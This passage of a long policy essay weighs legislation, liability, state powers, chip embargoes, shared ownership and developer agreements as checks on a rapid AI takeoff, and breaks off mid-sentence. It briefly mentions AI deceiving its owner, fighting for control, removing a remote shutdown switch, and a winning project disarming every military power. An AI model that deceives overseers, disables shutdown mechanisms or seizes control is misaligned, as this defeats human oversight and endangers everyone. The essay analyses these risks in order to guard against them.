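Amodei (2026) closed this gap five months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases when the risk to the public is unacceptable. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that officials could stop a model's training or use when its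 capabilities passed set limits and safeguards had not kept up.

Regulating the start of training also gives officials more time to act, because they may spot an illegal run well before takeoff begins. But the power to block models helps only if officials can tell which ones to block. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

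Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Takeoff begins roughly when AI matches human performance, so the ban would aim to prevent any winner from emerging. It applies to development as well as deployment, so it would cover internal models. A company that broke it would face dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

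The bill still has a measurement problem, because someone has to decide when a system matches human performance. But it handles delay better than most rules do. Advanced development would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a review process, however long that took. California's law, by contrast, lets a company carry on while officials read its reports.

In March, Sanders also introduced a simpler bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Inspectors can find a building site more easily than a training run. But existing data centres would keep running, and whoever already had the most chips would keep that advantage.

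None of this is likely to become federal law soon. The superintelligence bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The administration had instead issued an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

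### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's speed limit is the easiest of his principles to put into numbers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.

Suppose that each generation of models helps to build the next. If a generation takes $B$ days to build and then waits $w$ days before it may work on its successor, the number of generations in a year is

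$$n=\frac{365}{B+w}$$

A 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26, however fast each generation is built.

Recent releases allow a rough estimate of the wait's effect at the current pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates two successive Claude releases to 22 September and 9 November 2026, 48 days apart. If a generation took 48 days to build, Anthropic could produce 7.6 a year with no wait, 5.9 with a 14-day wait, 3.4 with a 60-day wait and 2.6 with a 90-day wait. The estimate is only rough because developers train several models side by side and release them some time after training.

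The effect on the three illustrative takeoffs is more striking. The next table shows this, assuming ten doublings of capability, as before, and one new generation of models per doubling.

| Illustrative takeoff | Generations a year with no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait | Length of takeoff with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks (fast) | about 260 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 years |
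| One year (medium) | 10 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.5 years |
| Twenty years (slow) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 22.5 years |

On these assumptions, the wait would stretch a two-week takeoff to two and a half years, long enough for many constraints to work that would otherwise fail. It would lengthen a twenty-year takeoff by only about an eighth. A legislature that didn't know how fast takeoff would be could therefore adopt the rule without giving up much if progress turned out to be slow.

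The assumptions are generous, however. If capability rose 32-fold with each generation, two generations would cover the whole takeoff and the 90-day waits would add only six months. Very small steps could also defeat the rule, because it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten improvements of 7% each nearly double capability, so the regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that completed the wait. Older models would continue the research during each wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, thinks the proposed waits would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. He is right that the rule limits how often new models can be used for research, but not how much better each one is.

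The rule also works only if outsiders can tell when training ended and what the model has been doing since. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see either of these things. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research from its 14 days, and it decides which projects qualify. A developer could also say that training was still under way while using an intermediate version of the model. Evaluators inside the company might catch this if they could read logs of each model's activity.

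If the authorities needed the usual 90 days to respond, a company that broke the rule on the first day of a 90-day wait would get the full benefit before anyone acted. The law would need a remedy that still worked afterwards, such as forbidding the company to use any successor that the new model had helped to build. Amodei's waiting period would also have to cover every developer. If the leader waited 90 days per generation and its closest rival didn't, a four-month lead could be gone by the second generation.

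### Liability and break-ups

Another approach is to leave development legal and charge companies for the danger. Robin Hanson proposed in 2023 that the developer of an AI that causes harm should pay extra damages if the case resembles the beginning of runaway AI growth. His formula is

$$D=(M+H)F^{N}$$

where $D$ is the payment, $H$ is the harm, and $M$ and $F$ are constants for legislators to choose. $N$ counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. They include self-improvement, deliberate deception, poor monitoring by the owner, and an AI that fights its owner for control. With $M$ and $H$ at \$1 million each and $F=5$ (illustrative values), a case with one warning sign would cost \$10 million. A case with four would cost \$1.25 billion, and a case with all eight would cost \$781 billion.

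Ordinary liability works badly for catastrophes because, once an AI has taken over, nobody can sue. Hanson's formula makes companies pay for small accidents that resemble early versions of a large one. This gives them a reason to fix the cause early, and regulators don't have to predict which models are dangerous. The formula has no effect if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, and few companies could pay \$781 billion, so the scheme would need compulsory insurance. Insurance might be its most useful part in a medium takeoff, because an insurer can raise premiums within weeks, while a lawsuit takes years.

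Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks liability alone would not be enough.

A government could also break up a dominant company. When the United States broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, it separated the local networks from the long-distance business. An AI company is easier to divide in one respect, because each half could take a complete copy of the best model. Neither would then be ahead of the other, and a government that depended on the technology would have a second supplier. But two equally capable companies would also have more reason to race each other. The process is also slow. In its case against Google over internet search, the Justice Department asked the court to make the company sell its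 Chrome browser. The judge refused almost five years after the suit began.

### How long governments take

Documented cases suggest how quickly a state can act. The table assumes that each process starts on the first day of takeoff, and shows how far takeoff has progressed when the process ends. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists 7 January 2025 as the date legislators proposed the law.

| Action and example | Time taken | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
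|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency court order: US deportation flights, 2025 | same day | first day | first day | first day |
| Regulator with an existing power: grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX after its second crash, 2019 | 3 days | 21% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Defense Production Act: from presidential order to a ventilator contract with General Motors, 2020 | 12 days | 86% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Preliminary injunction: Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, 2026 | 17 days | over | 5% | 0.2% |
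| State law: SB 53, from proposal to taking effect | 359 days | over | 98% | 5% |
| EU regulation: the AI Act, from proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models | 51 months | over | over for 3 years | 21% |
| Antitrust case: *United States v. Google*, from complaint to remedies | 58 months | over | over for almost 4 years | 24% |
| Break-up: AT&T, from complaint to separation | 109 months | over | over for 8 years | 45% |

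Even the fastest responses in the table don't guarantee results. In the deportation case, a judge in Washington ordered the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan migrants, but planes already in the air flew on. The aviation regulator grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash, but the two crashes had already killed 346 people.

Legislatures can also move much faster than they have on AI. In 2008 the British Parliament passed a law to nationalise the bank Northern Rock four days after the government announced the plan. In 2022 the EU adopted a regulation to save gas 16 days after the Commission proposed it. Both laws addressed problems that the people involved already understood. New York's AI law moved at a more typical pace. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed it in June 2025, the governor signed it that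 December, and an amended version followed in March 2026. It takes effect about 18 months after it first passed and will at first produce only documents.

The quick actions in the table all relied on existing powers. An agency that already had the authority to halt a training run could use it within days, even in a two-week takeoff. If Congress had to create the authority first, a one-year takeoff could end before the agency opened. Amodei warned in June that AI could go from a toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act.

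### Using emergency and investigative powers

The American government already has some broad powers over companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, direct scarce materials and compel companies to hand over information. President Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs, and President Donald Trump revoked that executive order on the first day of his second term. Congress wrote the Act to increase industrial production, so a company could argue in court that the Act gives the president no power to stop a training run.

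The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how a government might use such powers. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act or to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon. He chose the designation, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

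The government acted within days, which suggests that a determined president can put a leading company under severe pressure well inside a one-year takeoff. But officials were trying to remove safety restrictions. A later government may use strong state powers over AI companies for the opposite of what their supporters intended. Trump also gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to stop using the models, which is half the length of a one-year takeoff, and AI was much less embedded in government then than it might be during a takeoff.

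The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena can uncover information a company would never publish, and so can shorten the time needed to detect a breach. But the agency's authority here covers unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that truthfully announced a reckless training programme would be harder to pursue than one that misled customers about its safeguards.

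### Who controls the regulator?

The leading company would benefit from influencing a regulator with the power to block training. Westover and Sheffield fear that Amodei's plan could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance. A 90-day review harms a start-up that is running out of money more than a company with a four-month lead.

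Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. In a two-week takeoff, harm might become imminent only days before it was irreversible. Bullock proposed writing the strong bill that the essay describes to see whether Anthropic supports it.

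The aviation model that Amodei favours has a history of capture. American regulators delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and missed the flaw that caused both crashes. Testers whom AI companies choose and pay could come under similar pressure. In response, Amodei proposes that the government license and inspect private testers, and that decisions to block a model follow a defined process with protection against political favouritism. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. This safeguard looks the most useful, because a company would have to win over several governments at once. New York's law covers the regulator's costs through a compulsory levy on large developers, which is safer than voluntary fees because a developer can't withhold it after an unwelcome decision.

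Regulatory capture is a serious objection to any particular agency, but it doesn't justify having no regulator, because the company would then decide for itself. An agency should be judged by whether it would ever refuse the leading company something the company badly wanted. A legislature can make refusal more likely by making it the default until the company has proved its case.

### Nationalisation

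A government that can't control an AI project from outside could take it over. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. The government could buy a company, seize it, or put it under a temporary administrator. In July 2008 Congress gave a regulator the power to take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the regulator did so less than six weeks later. More than 17 years afterwards, it still controlled both companies.

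A president might also act without Congress. In April 1952 Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the mills went back to their owners 55 days after the order. At that pace, a court could reverse an unlawful seizure during a one-year takeoff, but in a two-week takeoff the ruling would come long after it was settled which developer won.

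After a takeover, a government would find it harder to keep an AI company running than a steel mill. It would still have the chips and model weights, but the researchers could resign, leaving officials dependent on the AI itself to explain how it works. Shutting the project down requires much less expertise. Police and electricians could do it in a day if the AI had not already spread to data centres elsewhere.

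The main objection to nationalisation is that a state which absorbs the leading project may become a winner that nobody can constrain, because the enforcer and the project would be under the same leadership. Existing rules such as SB 53 could lapse quickly. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. Amodei warns that governments could use AI to entrench themselves, and a nationalised project would be very useful to a small group planning a coup from within the state.

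Defenders of a state project can reply that a democratic government divides power among several institutions. After the Second World War, Congress moved nuclear weapons development from the army to a civilian commission and set up a congressional committee to oversee it. Elections and courts kept working even while the United States was the only country with the bomb. That precedent is encouraging, but the commission needed thousands of people to build and operate its weapons, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. A state with obedient AI would need far fewer people and might keep its lead.

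The reply is stronger if judges and legislators can stop the AI from acting. Amodei suggests that autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should have to respond to court orders and legislation. Congress could apply the same condition to a nationalised project by giving a court or an independent body its own means of switching the systems off. It could also authorise seizure only to halt a project, forbid the government from using the seized models for its own research, and set an expiry date for that authority. Congress would have to enact these limits before any seizure, because a president who already controlled the leading AI would have little reason to sign them into law.

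## Testing economic dependence and shared ownership

A leading project buys most of what it needs from suppliers who could refuse to sell. A cloud company can lock a customer out of its data centres in minutes, while a legislature may take years to authorise a shutdown. Suppliers keep this power until the project can replace what they provide or finishes its takeoff without them.

### What the project needs from others

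The timings below are rough estimates for a company that rents most of its computing power, as Anthropic does.

| Need | Who could withhold it | How soon the loss would hurt | When the project could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | chipmakers, their suppliers, exporting governments | months | years, if it had to build factories |
| Data centres already running | the companies that own them, or a government | minutes | weeks or months, if other owners have room |
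| Electricity | utilities, grid operators, a government | hours or days, depending on backup power | months or years, by building power plants |
| Capital | shareholders and lenders | when the cash runs out | once revenue covers costs |
| Customers | businesses and consumers | months, as revenue falls | once investors or other income pay the bills |
| Staff | researchers and engineers | days or weeks | once AI can do their work |

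A refusal to invest in Anthropic would take a long time to hurt the company. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses \$895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic had \$146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September 2026. It raised another \$81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Its five biggest computing deals will cost about \$103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company could make those payments for about two years with no revenue, provided that the banks didn't withdraw their credit, so a refusal to invest would come too late in a one-year takeoff.

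Customers also have less power than one would expect from revenue alone. Anthropic took in \$16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, but serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing. Most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. A boycott would free chips for research, and would hurt Anthropic only when it ran short of money.

A staff walkout would hurt much sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, AI agents at the company completed on their own 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them, so the company still needs its researchers. But takeoff starts when AI reaches roughly human-level ability, and staff may lose most of this bargaining power around then.

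### Cutting off new chips

An embargo on new chips leaves the project with everything it already has and stops only the growth. If its compute would otherwise have multiplied by $g$ each year, the share of compute that it has lost after $T$ years is

$$1-g^{-T}$$

Threefold growth is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. A newer Epoch AI figure is a little lower, with the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

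| Yearly growth without an embargo | Compute lost by the end of a two-week takeoff | By the end of a one-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3% | 60% |
| 3-fold | 4% | 67% |
| 4-fold | 5% | 75% |

By the end of the year, the embargo would leave the project with a third of the compute it would otherwise have had, which would delay the project but not stop it. A project whose compute triples over a year uses as much computing power in that year as its original chips would supply in 22 months. If research proceeds in proportion to compute, the embargo would stretch the one-year takeoff to 22 months and delay the two-week takeoff by about seven hours.

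The proportional assumption fits a project in which AI does all the research, because both the experiments and the AI researchers need chips. While people do the thinking, chips matter less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

With this formula and an unchanged supply of labour, the embargo would stretch the one-year takeoff to about 16 months.

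Even the longer delay might only change who wins. If the second project is four months behind and still gets new chips, it would finish in month 16, six months before the leader, whose takeoff now takes 22 months. An embargo on a single company therefore makes sense if its rival is safer, or if the government uses the extra months to bring both projects under control.

The calculation doesn't work for the twenty-year takeoff, because tripling compute every year for twenty years would multiply it 3.5 billion times. The life of the chips matters more. If they last five years, which is also the length of Anthropic's new equipment leases, the project would have none of its original chips left a quarter of the way through the takeoff. A company could hardly survive losing them, but a state might, since a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build. The state would also have to master the manufacturing.

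An embargo also has to cover second-hand and rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could rent the rest, it could expand its compute roughly seven- to tenfold without anyone making another chip.

### Who controls the supply

Chip manufacture is concentrated enough to make an embargo possible. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. China has found such suppliers hard to replace. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Multiplying the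 two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power produced of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028.

The gap is smaller for computers already in use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its data and China about 15%, although a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it. Chip exports could also narrow the gap quickly. The American think tank CFR calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

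These figures suggest that the United States and its allies could hold back a leading Chinese AI company for several years. They are less relevant if the leading company is American. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply it, but both depend on American military protection, and the US government may want the company to win.

### Switching off chips already in use

Turning off the project's existing data centres would remove all its compute at once, which could stop even a two-week takeoff. Whether anyone but a government can do this depends on who owns the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the companies they rent from could cut off their access. If Google were the leader, no outside owner could do the same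 to it.

Companies that sell computing capacity to AI developers have mixed motives. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s \$518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it computing capacity and develop their own AI. Cutting off that capacity would lose them money as investors but might help them as competitors. Neither motive depends much on whether Anthropic is behaving safely.

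Their contracts also restrict them. CNA's *Anthropic's \$518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that neither side can cancel the equipment leases connected with the chip designer Broadcom unless the other defaults. The exception is a deal to rent data centres from SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Either side can leave that deal with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). If given at the start of a takeoff, that notice would expire a quarter of the way through a one-year takeoff and long after a two-week one.

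Anthropic could probably survive losing one of the companies that rent it computing capacity. The data firm PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost \$3 billion to \$5 billion, less than the \$5.6 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has also built software that spreads its work across four families of chips, as UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to \$567 billion on computing capacity* describes. The company would be in serious trouble only if all its suppliers acted against it together, and a government is better placed than any of them to arrange that.

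### Better software weakens the hold of chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so software must account for roughly a tenfold gain. A project under embargo could still benefit from better software on the chips it has. A poorly equipped rival could benefit too, and might match today's leader in a year or two with a small fraction of the hardware. However, the estimate measures the cost of repeating a known result, and a leader trying to stay ahead needs new results.

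Training also takes less compute than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. He credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had been proposing since June that regulators cover large developers' models trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

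By a rough calculation, a Chinese developer that had stolen the recipe could train a model with $10^{26}$ operations at one site, using a modest share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. The previous largest had the equivalent of 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Horinger must have the equivalent of about 50,000 or more. At an illustrative rate of $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second each, that many H100s would complete $10^{26}$ operations in 58 days.

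*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had referred only to "most" of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

Developers also need chips to discover the recipe. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company runs many experiments for each model it releases. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that this share falls below 50% after allowing for the extra research compute that the company would have bought to supply its faster researchers. OpenAI also attributes its steep progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and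 only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

Some discoveries might also yield much less if compute stopped growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A project limited to its current chips would never get the larger gain. Davidson guesses that this effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale.

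Together, these findings favour limiting a project's total research compute over limiting its largest training run. A regulator who watched only for very large runs could miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Capping the total number of research chips would also slow experiments, though software would keep improving on the remaining chips.

### Do debts restrain a project or push it to race?

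Anthropic told prospective investors that it would spend at least \$518 billion on computing over a decade, and that about 80% of this either could not be cancelled or was due even if it didn't use the capacity. Later reports give much higher totals, up to \$895.4 billion by 2045. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that the published figures combine different contracts and dates, so they are hard to compare.

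Debts this large give Anthropic a reason not to pause training. Spread evenly over ten years, the non-cancellable part comes to about \$41 billion a year, so the company would owe some \$10 billion during a 90-day pause. An essay on Common Dreams argues that these commitments, together with quarterly targets for shareholders, give the company a strong incentive not to pause, and that pension savers who own the shares will also oppose a pause. It calls for a legal power to pause training, which no such contract could override.

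One of the contracts directly penalises slow growth. Anthropic can pay Broadcom for some of its equipment with up to \$42 billion in notes that carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add about \$1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount.

But if Anthropic paused training, it could use the training chips to serve customers, who it says want more computing capacity than it can supply. That might even raise revenue for a few months, until rivals had better models to sell. The debts push Anthropic to earn money, which requires racing only to the extent that customers insist on the newest model.

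Lenders have no vote on when Anthropic trains its next model, although they have more reason than shareholders to oppose a gamble on dominance. They receive the same repayment whether the company does well or comes to dominate the world, so they gain nothing from the gamble. Shareholders keep the profits if it succeeds and can lose no more than their investment if it fails. Lenders can charge more for new loans, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that the company's bonds are set to get a junk rating. But a high interest rate gives Anthropic a further reason to increase its revenue.

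So far the debts haven't ruled out a short delay. Eleven days after the share listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He said the company would wait longer if its security work was not ready. This is evidence against the view that the commitments force Anthropic to race, but it is limited because smaller research projects continued and the company had just raised enough money to cover a much longer delay. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but notes that by Amodei's account it is still racing to superintelligence.

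### Open Global Investment

Other proposals try to make winning matter less by giving the losers a share of the gains. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop advanced AI. Foreign states, including rivals, could invest up to a high limit, such as 20% of a company per country. The host government would still regulate the company and could halt its development of more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

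Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one such company or several. If there is one, the host government might help it win, for example by waiving competition law and restricting its rivals' access to chips. If there are several, investors who can't tell which will win could buy shares in all of them.

Shared ownership might make a race less intense. In the earlier example of two evenly matched rivals, the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. If each rival owns 10% of the other's project, the winner keeps about 9,000 units and the loser gets about 1,000, so the winner ends up with nine times as much as the loser instead of 10,000 times. If each side still values resources by order of magnitude, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 3,000 units, up from 100.

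But money may not be what the rivals want most. A Chinese government that owned 10% of an American company would still fear the weapons the company could design for the Pentagon. Bostrom acknowledges that owning shares wouldn't currently make America's rivals give up their own projects, but thinks it might make those projects somewhat smaller or less urgent.

Rich people own most shares, which is an obvious objection to open investment. Bostrom replies that worldwide share ownership is still slightly more equal than ownership of an American state project would be. If every American had an equal stake in the state project, the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere would have nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything, would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

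Measuring how much the best-off 1% of the world's people would hold reverses this result. In the state project, they would hold about 24% of the total, since 4.2% of people would split it equally. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and share ownership is even more concentrated. Open investment would include more countries but give much more to the very rich. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them, which would help if they bought before prices rose.

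Sharing profits is also different from sharing control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If the founders held 1% of all shares and the public held the rest as one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Anthropic's listing gave its co-founders a milder version of this advantage.

### Expropriation and enforcement

The host government might seize the company once it saw how much power was at stake. Bostrom hopes that politicians and business leaders who owned shares would oppose this, and suggests treaties and data centres abroad as further protection. He also proposes a remote switch, for which each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while enough of these countries kept sending approval. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to approve, any six could shut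 down the data centres by withholding approval.

The same switch could restrain the company. If approvals were due every week, the data centres would stop within a week of a collective refusal. That would be soon enough in a two-week takeoff if the countries noticed the danger in the first few days. But the company's engineers, its AI or the host government might remove the switch. Inspectors would have to be able to detect tampering, and the countries would need to refuse approval as soon as inspectors found it.

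Protection from seizure may also weaken legitimate regulation. Having assets and influential shareholders in each of ten countries makes a company harder to shut down for safety reasons as well as harder to nationalise. In its promises, the host would have to state clearly which orders it could still give.

Enforcing shared ownership after one project wins is a deeper problem. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to disarm every military power, after which it alone would decide whether to share power. Shares would be worthless if the project could ignore the courts that enforce them. Defenders of shared ownership can answer that shareholders would already have influenced the company by then, through its directors and through governments that wanted to protect their investments. That influence helps in a takeoff lasting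 a year or more, but in a two-week takeoff shareholders would have little time even to meet.

Bostrom presents the model as an option for the period before superintelligence, and accepts that ordinary regulation would fall behind in a very rapid takeoff. In that case he would want officials working inside the company or in a formal partnership with it. He is not highly confident in the model and developed it so that people could compare it with others. Its main attraction is that it needs no new institution, because the present system of publicly traded companies is already an imperfect version of it.

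### Windfall taxes and public stakes

A windfall tax takes part of any profit above a set level. Unlike the Windfall Clause, it doesn't need the company's consent, and a government can introduce one quickly. Britain announced a windfall tax on oil and gas producers on 26 May 2022, and the law passed seven weeks later. At that speed, a tax could be in force well before the middle of a one-year takeoff.

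Taxing the winner does little to reduce the incentive to race unless the loser benefits. In the example of the two rivals, a 50% tax would cut the winner's prize from 10,000 units to 5,000. If the money stayed in the winner's country, the loser would still have 1 unit and almost as strong a reason to race. Sending some of it abroad would help more. Bostrom notes that if the winnings were astronomically large, a tiny fraction of them would meet everyone's material needs. He also notes that some people and states care about having more than others, a desire no such payment can satisfy.

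A growing company may also have no profit to tax. Anthropic reported a net loss of \$80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, although \$72.4 billion of this was an accounting change. Before its listing, the press reported a valuation of almost \$2 trillion. A public fund with 10% of the shares would have had a stake worth about \$200 billion, while a tax on profits would have raised little or nothing. Shares also let the public benefit from reinvested earnings before the company declares a profit.

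Public ownership also gives a government votes, but it may not use them. When the United States acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A government that depends on a company's share price has a reason to regulate it leniently. An independent fund with a duty to pass its dividends to citizens would separate the owner from the regulator. The fund would need to acquire the shares before takeoff, while the company still wants investors and the courts can still enforce their rights.

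## Testing agreements among AI developers

Shareholders and suppliers mostly earn more when the leading project moves faster. Its closest rivals would rather it slowed down, and they understand its work better than other outsiders do. Each developer might therefore agree to hold back if the others did too.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled why developers might take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. The model has four variables:

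- Capability, $c$, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$.
- Safety level, $s$, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, $e$, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams is $n$.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI then works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

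Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 1. The stronger team can choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.5. The weaker team could match that only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The stronger team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

If enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can raise its safety level to 0.8. To beat it, the weaker team would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, so winning would be worth less than 0.4. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The weaker team stays out, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is

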